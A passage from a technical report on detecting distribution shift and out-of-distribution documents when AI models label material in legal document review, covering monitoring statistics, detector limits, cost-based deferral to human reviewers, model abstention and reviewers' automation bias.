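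*Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that p-values can stay uniform after the distribution has changed, even with the best possible score. The warehouse mailbox might be nearly such a case, because each complaint is about as near to its closest match in the sample as any other email. MMD could still detect the change because it is sensitive to how common each kind of document is.

### Documents that arrive in waves

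Testing every new delivery of documents increases the risk of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the threshold by 12 would keep the total risk below 5%, but lawyers seldom know in advance how many deliveries there will be. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) adds that simple corrections like this are too conservative when the tests depend on one another.

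Newer methods can check for a shift after every document. They measure the evidence for one as the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets on each p-value at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. For example, the software could multiply the gambler's total by 1.8 when a document's p-value is at or below 0.05, and by 0.958 otherwise. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 0.958 ≈ 1, so the total has no tendency to grow.

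The chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. An alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. If 9% of the new documents have p-values at or below 0.05, as in the new custodian's files, the total roughly quadruples with every 100 documents and typically passes 20 after about 220. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package with this kind of alarm.

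Those odds are fair only if the reference set is so large that chance differences in it don't matter. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out the fair odds for a fixed reference set. With 999 reference documents, if c of the first t − 1 new documents had p-values at or below 0.05, the chance that the next one does is

(50 + c) / (999 + t).

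This is 5% for the first document. After 2,000 documents with 180 low p-values, it rises to 230/3,000, or 7.7%, because the high count may partly reflect an unlucky reference set. Each further low p-value is then weaker evidence of a shift. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed reference set limits the power of every test that makes no assumptions about the distribution, no matter how long monitoring continues.

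Adding each new document to the reference set would make later documents from the same new source look familiar. A firm can avoid this by adding a new kind of document only after measuring the model's accuracy on it.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, tested monitors on text with only 30 reference items. They controlled the average number of items before a false alarm, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of ever having one to 5%. If the average is 1,000 documents and the monitor restarts after each alarm, a review of a million documents would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

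In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and it soon found the one about ambiance. In another test, a known update changed the model that drafted clinical notes at a California hospital system. The new drafts had a different overall structure, and a monitor based on embeddings detected the change faster than the one based on questions. Results from the question-based monitor are easier to act on, however, because a lawyer who learns that far more documents now mention rebates can judge whether that matters.

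Confidentiality may limit what a supplier can monitor. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that tracks structured descriptions of queries instead of their text. In document review, the descriptions could record each document's language, length and file type.

Detecting a change in the reviewing model requires a different test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to its first token at different times. It found dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial language model API endpoints. If a tool returns only labels, a firm could rerun the same few hundred documents with each delivery and check whether more labels change than usual.

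### Harmless differences and harmful ones

A low p-value is evidence that two sets of documents differ, but the difference may not affect accuracy. A classifier could separate two custodians' emails by their signatures alone, which seldom affect whether an email is responsive. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a change in the angle from which objects were photographed, but the image classifier remained as accurate as before.

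*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, explains that the loss of accuracy depends on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, which no test without labels can measure. The study's detector raised false alarms on 50% of harmless shifts. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence cut this to 17%, while the detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The gain may be smaller in document review, where language models are often confident in wrong labels.

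Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that shifts in real chatbot prompts can make small models perform much worse. They fine-tuned models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models lost an average of 73% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on matching prompts. Both the measured shift and the losses grew over time. The 73% is a poor guide to how many labels a shift would make wrong, because a losing answer can still be correct and a general-purpose model that follows a review prompt hasn't been fine-tuned on one group's documents.

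Tests without labels can't detect a concept shift, such as a judge's narrowing of a request, as *The Window Dilemma* (2026) points out.

A harmful shift can also affect too few documents to show up in the total. Suppose 40 of the new custodian's 2,000 documents are chats, the model misses every responsive chat, and half of the chats have p-values at or below 0.05. If the other documents are ordinary, the expected number of p-values that low is 1,960 × 0.05 + 20 = 118. That is only about one standard deviation above the 100 expected without a shift, so the test would usually not detect the shift. If the firm tested the 40 chats separately, it would find 20 low p-values where it expected 2, an excess of about 13 standard deviations.

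Testing groups of documents separately works only for groups the firm can identify, such as file types or date ranges. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Testing 50 ordinary groups at a 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms on average, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

To find out whether a shift is harmful, someone usually has to label some of the new documents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with those that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classifies as new. This can reveal a problem quickly, but accuracy on these documents may be much lower than on the whole batch. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a few human labels with many from a model to track the error rate itself, and raises an alarm only when that rate has risen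 too far. To track recall, reviewers have to label enough responsive documents, which is difficult in a group as small as the 40 chats.

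## How far can the detectors be trusted?

Detectors measure a distance, a probability or a disagreement between answers, and people infer from the result that a document comes from a population they haven't tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference is unsound for the most common detectors, and that no change to the scoring rule will fix it.

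### What the scores measure

The main criticism applies to detectors built on a classifier trained only on in-distribution examples. Such a classifier can give an input from another population an ordinary internal vector, which produces a low distance score. It can also label the input confidently, which produces a low uncertainty score.

In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur and legs, so their vectors fell almost entirely among the cats' vectors. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another classifier, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Similarly, a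 classifier that recognises leases by the word "premises" might place a warehouse insurance policy among the leases.

To find out how much of the error was avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images using labelled examples of both. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best any detector could do with the same vectors. The researchers tested four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of objects outside those categories, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one.

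Irrelevant information in the vectors caused another part of the error. Mahalanobis distance includes deviations in every direction, even those in which the unfamiliar images don't differ from familiar ones. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the main 32 to 256 directions and reduced the vectors to those. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A firm that tunes a detector on chat exports may therefore make it worse at finding insurance policies.

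Uncertainty scores failed in two ways. Familiar photographs showing several objects got uncertain labels, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to none of the 1,000 categories, got labels as confident as those of familiar photographs. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, based on the highest label probability, also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

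### Remedies that help only in part

Larger models trained on more data did better. The share of photographs from outside the 1,000 categories that were accepted fell from 77% with a mid-sized model to 56% with the largest. Even with the largest model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best real detector did worse. Part of the benefit of scale may come from earlier training on similar images, since detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training included the collection the unfamiliar photographs came from.

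Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels on an extra set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most tests with new categories, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in a different style or with image noise, because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about too much. Fine-tuning a review model to be uncertain about chats could similarly make it worse at labelling scanned emails.

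Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to label inputs as keyboards, porcupines or "other", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It labelled bottles and cans "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is weak evidence about how a "none of these" option in a prompt would perform, because a language model can apply the words of the label without having seen examples.

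Measuring only epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from missing knowledge, didn't solve the problem either. This uncertainty shrinks as the classifier trains on more examples, even for inputs unlike any of them. In one experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The likelihood ratio and the classifier that separated BBC articles from general web pages come closer to this than a plain distance does, because both compare two populations. But their results depend on how well the chosen background data represents the unfamiliar documents.

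### Do the image results apply to text?

The study's only language experiment used BART, an older model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96% of the time on familiar sentence pairs. Thresholds on four uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. They accepted 83% to 88% of pairs based on Wikipedia, though the paper's main text puts this figure above 92%. Many of BART's confident answers on the caption pairs may have been correct, because those pairs use the same three labels as the familiar ones. A law firm would still want to know that the source had changed, because nobody had measured the error rate on captions.

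The criticism of distance scores is weaker for general-purpose language models. A classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks can work without learning what distinguishes dogs from cats, but a model trained to predict all kinds of text predicts better if its vectors distinguish insurance policies from leases.

The LLaMA experiments by Liu and colleagues support this. Uncertainty scores did much worse than distance scores, which were close to perfect when the texts came from different datasets. When the familiar texts were newsgroup posts, the highest label probability had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.62. When they were film reviews, its AUROC fell from 0.91 with the smallest model to 0.78 with the largest.

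Distance-based detection of near-OOD texts improved with model size on travel questions, as it did on banking questions. Cosine distance missed 74% of the unfamiliar travel questions with the smallest model and 8% with the largest.

Classifiers fine-tuned on documents fall in between. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, removed one category at a time from a set of tobacco-company documents, retrained a document classifier on the rest, and tested whether detectors could identify documents from the missing category. The paper repeats the test with newsgroup posts and a text classifier. The table compares the best of three detectors with an oracle that had labelled examples of the missing category.

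| Missing category | Best detector (AUROC) | Oracle (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Forms | 0.914 | 0.967 |
| Scientific documents | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| Résumés | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Newsgroup on Apple hardware | 0.595 | 0.882 |

The gap is 5 to 10 points for the documents and 29 points for the newsgroup, where the familiar categories included other computer newsgroups. These figures are approximate because the oracle and two of the three detectors used different measurements from the same classifier.

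A distance score can rank documents the wrong way round. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a score based on how a small language model's internal vectors change from layer to layer, with ordinary tweets as the familiar texts and hateful tweets as the unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.644, but on the same measurements, distance from the familiar texts had an AUROC of 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The centre of the hateful group was farther from the reference than that of the ordinary group, but the hateful tweets were so tightly clustered that their individual distances were more often smaller than those of ordinary tweets.

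The reversal can occur because a group's average squared distance from the reference mean has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

Suppose each document has ten coordinates, so that familiar documents have an average Mahalanobis score of about 10, nearly all of it from spread. If the centre of the chat exports has a score of 3 and the chats have half the variance of the familiar documents, their average score is about 8, with 3 from the centre and 5 from spread. The average chat therefore looks more ordinary than the average familiar document. Exports from a single application could plausibly form such a group, because they share a layout and contain similar short messages.

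Saghir found the same reversal for ironic tweets, but not for spam or for prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. A firm can't tell whether it will happen without testing the detector on some unfamiliar documents.

### Limits that apply to every detector

The input sometimes lacks the information a detector needs, as when a checklist loses its ticks in conversion. If an email and a chat message both consist of the words "fine, do it", a detector that uses only the text cannot distinguish the one from a tested source. Adding the file type would solve the problem in this case.

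*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general limit on detection. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no method that learns only from familiar examples is guaranteed to come close to the best possible detector, however many examples it has.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that ruling out overlap still gives no general guarantee, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many populations. Suppose a firm samples 1,000 contracts and finds no distribution agreements. The population may contain a few that the sample missed, or none. A distribution agreement that turns up later would be in-distribution in the first case and OOD in the second, but the detector has the same 1,000 contracts to learn from in both.

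Detection becomes possible in principle if every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any document within τ of a reference document and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar document, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

In practice, nobody knows τ for a collection of contracts, and there may be no gap between near-OOD documents and familiar ones. The firm also can't tell in advance how many reference documents it needs unless it knows a limit on how far apart familiar documents can be.

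These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar document, but they do not imply that a particular detector will miss chat exports. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data is easier than the worst case. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors.

### Why benchmark scores flatter detectors

Many tests are too easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark covering 40 detection methods for images, reports that most of the unfamiliar datasets used in earlier research belong in its far-OOD group. On ImageNet, the ASH method had an AUROC of 0.96 on far-OOD images but only 0.78 on near-OOD ones. Rankings also changed between datasets. On near-OOD images, ASH scored higher than nearest-neighbour distance on ImageNet (0.78 versus 0.71) but lower on a smaller dataset (0.75 versus 0.91).

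Taking unfamiliar examples from an unrelated dataset also introduces differences unrelated to their content. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) warns that detectors can exploit such differences between image collections. *ICONIC-444* (2026) adds that some models' training data may already have included the supposedly unfamiliar material.

Differences in length can raise a text detector's score. In Saghir's study, one detector's AUROC on spam messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length. The higher figure is still valid, because length is a real difference that could help a firm find short chats among long emails. But length would not help it find chats as long as the emails.

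According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), researchers also tuned most detectors at the time on samples from the same unfamiliar dataset they used to test them. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that under a more realistic test, the detectors of that period performed close to chance on realistic images.

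Some detectors are more sensitive than others to the data used to tune them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, reported similar results whichever unfamiliar dataset was used for tuning. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning dataset could change both the FPR95 of newer detectors and their ranking.

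A detector can also be tuned without unfamiliar data. Researchers hid some of the familiar categories, trained a model on the rest, and tuned the detector to flag the hidden ones. They repeated this with different hidden categories and chose the settings that worked best on average. Those settings performed roughly as well as settings tuned on unfamiliar data. A firm could do something similar by removing all spreadsheets from its reference set, checking whether the detector flags them, and then repeating the test with board papers.

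The hidden documents must be absent from both the classifier's training data and the reference set. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 for memos because both still contained them. With the memos removed, the same detector reached 0.911. The method also tests only document types the firm already has.

The threshold is a further problem. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, whereas a user has to choose one in advance. They tested ODIN on photographs of house numbers, where it had an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold chosen using those photographs, its error rate was 18.5%. With a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. A second detector, with an AUROC of 0.99, missed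 about 5% with either threshold.

### How many flags are correct?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar documents are rare. In the collection of 980,000 ordinary documents and 20,000 chat exports, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary documents flags the other 5%, which is 49,000 documents. The table compares two detectors with random guessing. FPR95 is the share of chats accepted at this threshold.

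| FPR95 | Chats caught | Chats missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| 0.40 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 49,000 | 20% |
| 0.95 (guessing) | 1,000 | 19,000 | 49,000 | 2% |

Both detectors are realistic. In Liu and colleagues' near-OOD tests, cosine distance had a false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) of 0.08 with the largest model on travel questions and 0.42 with the second largest on banking questions.

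The share of correct flags is a poor way to compare the two. It differs by only eight points, although the weaker detector misses eight times as many chats. Even a detector that caught every chat would be right on only 29% of its flags, because the 49,000 false alarms would remain. In general,

share of correct flags = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a),

where π is the share of unfamiliar documents in the collection, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and a is the share of ordinary documents that it flags. For the better detector, this is 0.019/(0.019 + 0.049), or 28%.

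The result depends heavily on π. If the million documents included only 200 chats, the better detector would flag about 50,000 documents, including 190 of the chats, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. If half the documents were chats, 95% of the flags would be correct. The detector's AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases. As Fang and colleagues note, AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

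A stricter threshold that accepted 99% of ordinary documents would reduce the false alarms to 9,800. If the detector still caught 15,000 chats, 60% of its flags would be correct. But FPR95 describes only one threshold, so it doesn't show how many chats the detector would catch at another.

The number of flags gives only limited information about how many chats there are. A million ordinary documents should produce about 50,000 flags, while this collection produces 68,000 with the better detector and 61,000 with the weaker one. But if the threshold is set from 999 reference documents, the true false-alarm rate can easily be as high as 6.4%. That rate would produce 64,000 flags even with no chats, so the weaker detector's 61,000 would look normal. With 9,999 reference documents, the false-alarm rate would usually stay below 5.5%, and 61,000 flags would be a clear sign of a shift.

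### What an incomplete screen can find

A detector that misses many unfamiliar documents can still reveal that they exist. Chat exports, for example, tend to arrive together and share a file type. If a lawyer reads 50 random flags from the weaker detector, about ten will be chats, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 50,000. The lawyer can then search for that file type and find the 8,000 chats that the detector missed.

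This doesn't work for unfamiliar documents scattered through the collection. Suppose a million documents include 40 insurance policies, with nothing in their file names or folders to identify them. The weaker detector would flag about 50,000 documents, including about 24 of the policies. A random sample of 50 flagged documents would have only about a 2% chance of including one of the policies.

Screening works better for shifts that the firm can foresee. Li and colleagues' "other" label worked for bottles and cans because they resembled the cups in its training examples. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, outlier exposure, which trains on extra unfamiliar images, had an AUROC of 0.88 on near-OOD images in one test, while no method without such images exceeded 0.81. A firm that expects insurance policies could train a detector on policies from public sources. For chats, a rule based on file type may be enough.

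Li and colleagues argue that, for covariate shift, a model that handles the changed inputs is often better than a detector that flags them. Current language models may label many chats correctly without special preparation. But to rely on that, a firm has to measure the error rate on chats, which it can do only after someone notices that the collection contains them.

An unflagged document is less likely to be unfamiliar than one chosen at random, but the firm can't treat it as tested. Chats make up 2% of the million documents before screening, about 0.1% of the documents that the better detector accepts, and about 0.9% of those that the weaker one accepts. Either detector could also be more likely to miss the chats that matter most to the case, because a chat about prices written in full sentences may look more like an email than a string of abbreviations does.

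## What should happen to a flagged document?

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* describes a design in which a person handles every text the detector flags. A firm can also accept the model's answer despite the flag, try another model or prompt, or stop and re-test the whole workflow. The best choice depends largely on whether the document is an isolated case or belongs to a new type.

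A single insurance policy among 5,000 supply agreements should go to a person. Reading it takes a few minutes, and the data room doesn't contain enough policies to test the model on them.

Reading all 20,000 chat exports at 50 an hour would take 400 hours. Lawyers could instead hold back the model's labels, label a random sample of 400 chats in eight hours, and compare their labels with the model's. If the model does well enough, the chats join the characterised input distribution. If not, the lawyers can change the prompt or the file conversion and test again on fresh chats. At a richness of 7.3%, 400 chats would include about 29 responsive ones, so a measured recall of 88% would be uncertain by about 12 points either way.

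When text conversion has failed, for example by losing the ticks on a checklist, it makes sense to send the document to another model that can read an image of the page. Re-testing everything makes sense when a change affects every document, such as when the supplier replaces the model or a judge narrows the request. Accepting the answer is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm.

### Coverage and risk

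A selective predictor answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which the firm accepts its answer, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. If the score used to decide which answers to accept is useful, risk falls as the firm accepts fewer of them, whereas a useless score gives a flat curve.

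*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives one example, from clinical text, of how sending some answers for review can lower the error rate among those accepted. The error rate was 28.5% when every answer was accepted and 15.6% when 72.3% were accepted. In the second case, about 564 wrong answers were accepted and 861 wrong answers were sent for review. Those figures imply that about 62% of the answers sent for review were wrong.

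An OOD detector may produce a much flatter risk-coverage curve because it ranks documents by unfamiliarity rather than by how likely the model is to mislabel them. If the model labels unfamiliar chats as accurately as emails, deferring the chats lowers coverage without lowering risk.

Deferring a document also doesn't correct any errors until somebody reviews it. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, therefore evaluates the model and its human reviewers as one system.

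### When is review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the model's label is wrong and h the probability that the reviewer's label is wrong. Let L be the cost of a wrong label and c the cost of reviewing one document. Accepting the model's label costs pL on average, and deferring costs c + hL. The firm should defer when

pL > c + hL, or equivalently p > h + c/L.

If reviewers make no mistakes, a document should go to a person when the expected cost of an error, pL, exceeds the cost of review, c. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on this trade-off to Chow in 1970. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the review cost and the expert's error rate in its break-even threshold.

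The better detector in the earlier example flagged 68,000 documents, of which 19,000 were chats and 49,000 were false alarms. At 50 an hour, reading them takes 1,360 hours. If an hour costs $100, the review costs $2 per document and $136,000 in total.

Suppose a wrong label costs $25 on average, reviewing a document costs $2, the model mislabels 20% of the chats and 5% of the ordinary documents, and reviewers make no mistakes. The break-even error rate is 2/25, or 8%, so only the chats are worth reviewing.

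| Documents read | Hours | Cost of review | Cost of errors prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 68,000 flagged | 1,360 | $136,000 | $156,250 | $20,250 |
| The 19,000 flagged chats | 380 | $38,000 | $95,000 | $57,000 |

The answer changes if the error is disclosing a privileged document, which the other side normally has no right to see, such as a client's confidential request for legal advice. If one disclosure costs $50,000, review breaks even when it prevents one disclosure for every 25,000 documents read. Reading all 68,000 flagged documents then pays for itself if it prevents three disclosures.

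By the same arithmetic, many unflagged documents would be worth reading too. A model that made no such error on a test sample of 1,000 could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3%, 75 times the break-even rate. A better way to save time is to skip documents that the firm won't hand over. If the model labelled 10% of the flagged documents responsive, checking those for privilege would take 136 hours. This relies on the model's "not responsive" labels, but a document wrongly given that label stays with the firm, so the mistake can't disclose anything.

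The hardest number to estimate is p, because a detector's score is not a probability of error. Labelling a random sample of a few hundred flagged documents from each group would give a rough estimate for common mistakes, but not for errors as rare as 1 in 25,000.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need about three and a half weeks for the 1,360 hours. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a limited review budget should go first to documents where an error is likely, harmful, easy to check and fixable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that uses reviewers' feedback to learn when to defer to them. The feedback arrives late and covers only the cases the system deferred. A firm that checks only flagged documents likewise doesn't learn whether the answers it accepted were correct.

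### Setting a threshold by error rate

A firm may prefer to choose an acceptable error rate and derive the threshold from it. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) does this for any loss that cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter. In document review, the loss could be 1 when the firm accepts a wrong label and 0 otherwise, because deferring more documents cannot increase it.

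Let λ be the strictness of the threshold, R(λ) the average loss on n labelled documents, and α the target. The firm chooses the smallest λ for which

(n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next document. With 999 labelled documents and a target of 2%, the firm tightens the threshold until it would accept wrong labels on at most 19 of them. The chance of accepting a wrong label on the next document is then at most 2%, averaged over the samples the firm might have drawn.

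This 2% is a share of all documents, so if the firm accepts only half of them, up to 4% of the accepted labels could be wrong. The method above cannot directly control the error rate among accepted labels, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate by removing correct labels. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter.

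The guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails when the new documents come from a different population. Suppose chats make up 2% of the collection, and the model gives 30% of them a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold. The rate of these errors is then 30% for chats instead of 2%, but it rises only to about 2.6% for the whole collection (0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30%).

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to labelled documents that are relevant to the new one. This could help if the sample contained some chats, but reweighting a sample without any adds no information about them.

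### Asking a second model

A second model costs much less than a reviewer, but it may be no more accurate than the first model. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts correctly. Passing the least confident 10% of its answers to the larger Gemma 4 31B raised accuracy to 93.4%, while passing 50% lowered it to 87.7%. Gemma correctly answered only 37 of the prompts that the small model got wrong, and it missed 100 that the small model got right. A perfect rule for choosing between the two models would have reached only 95.7%.

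Requiring two models to agree can work better. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on CaseHOLD, where a model reads a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, then chooses which of five holdings the case is cited for. The study added a "none of these" option and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items.

On the items set aside for the comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Demir then accepted its answer only when it agreed with pplx-decider, a decision model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong choices fell to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews, where the correct holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

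Requiring agreement led to 9.4 wrong choices and 12.7 unnecessary reviews per 100 items, compared with 18.4 and 3.0 under the other policy. If a wrong choice is k times as bad as an unnecessary review, requiring agreement is better once k exceeds about 1.1. With k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong choices fell to about 2% or less.

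### Do models decline when they should?

Deferral would be easier if the model declined to label documents that fit none of its labels, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises or missing information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, but did not solve the problem.

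Those models are now old, but newer ones still have difficulty. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

| Model | Abstained, correct answer offered | Abstained, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
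| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average. A model that doesn't know the answer has reason to abstain whether or not the correct option is present, so the high rates in the first column are not necessarily a fault. No expert checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may also be defensible.

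Demir's test is closer to document review, because the passage given to the model contains most of the evidence. When the correct holding was missing, the six general-purpose models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of items. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models might do better. Jev, the most cautious decision model, chose a holding in 30% of these items, but it also abstained on 26% of the items with a correct holding.

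*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to Minecraft after the supplied documentation was written. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how often it responded that it didn't have the answer. Without the documentation, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models give this response less often and deny more often that the feature existed. A due-diligence model could make the same mistake by reporting that an amendment doesn't exist when nobody has given it the file.

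Prompt wording also affects whether a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an instruction to abstain below a stated confidence level worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma 3 until the researchers reworded it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that training can improve abstention. A firm that adds a "none of these" label can test whether the model uses it by giving the model a few dozen documents that fit no other label.

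### Reviewers who trust the label

The cost rule depends on h, the reviewer's error rate. Seeing the model's answer first can raise h through automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The strength of this bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

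A model's recommendations can still improve legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection files against legal requirements. Students who saw a model's recommendations, with quotations from the file, were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than those who did not. The assisted students caught most of the model's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly.

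Reviewers miss more errors when spotting them takes specialist knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that came from company reports but were presented as AI output. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. When participants had to type in the right value, they corrected fewer wrong figures but also changed fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall.

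A flagged document may be as unfamiliar to the reviewer as to the model. A junior lawyer who doesn't know an office nickname for a secret discount may make the same mistake as the model. If h is as high as p, review wastes money at any value of L. The document should instead go to someone who can interpret it, such as an employee from that office or a lawyer from the relevant country.

Showing reviewers the model's labels can also bias a test of the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. Using those labels as the standard raised the model's measured F1 by as much as 0.56 on some categories. Reviewers who are estimating p should therefore not see the model's label until they have chosen their own.

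Reviewers may also stop looking closely if most flags are false alarms. In the example, the model's label is correct on about 91% of the 68,000 flagged documents, so reviewers would spend most of the 1,360 hours confirming correct labels. Beck and colleagues found no sign that three correct suggestions at the start made people less careful later, but their task had only ten screens. A firm could measure attention during a long review by mixing in documents whose labels it knows are wrong.

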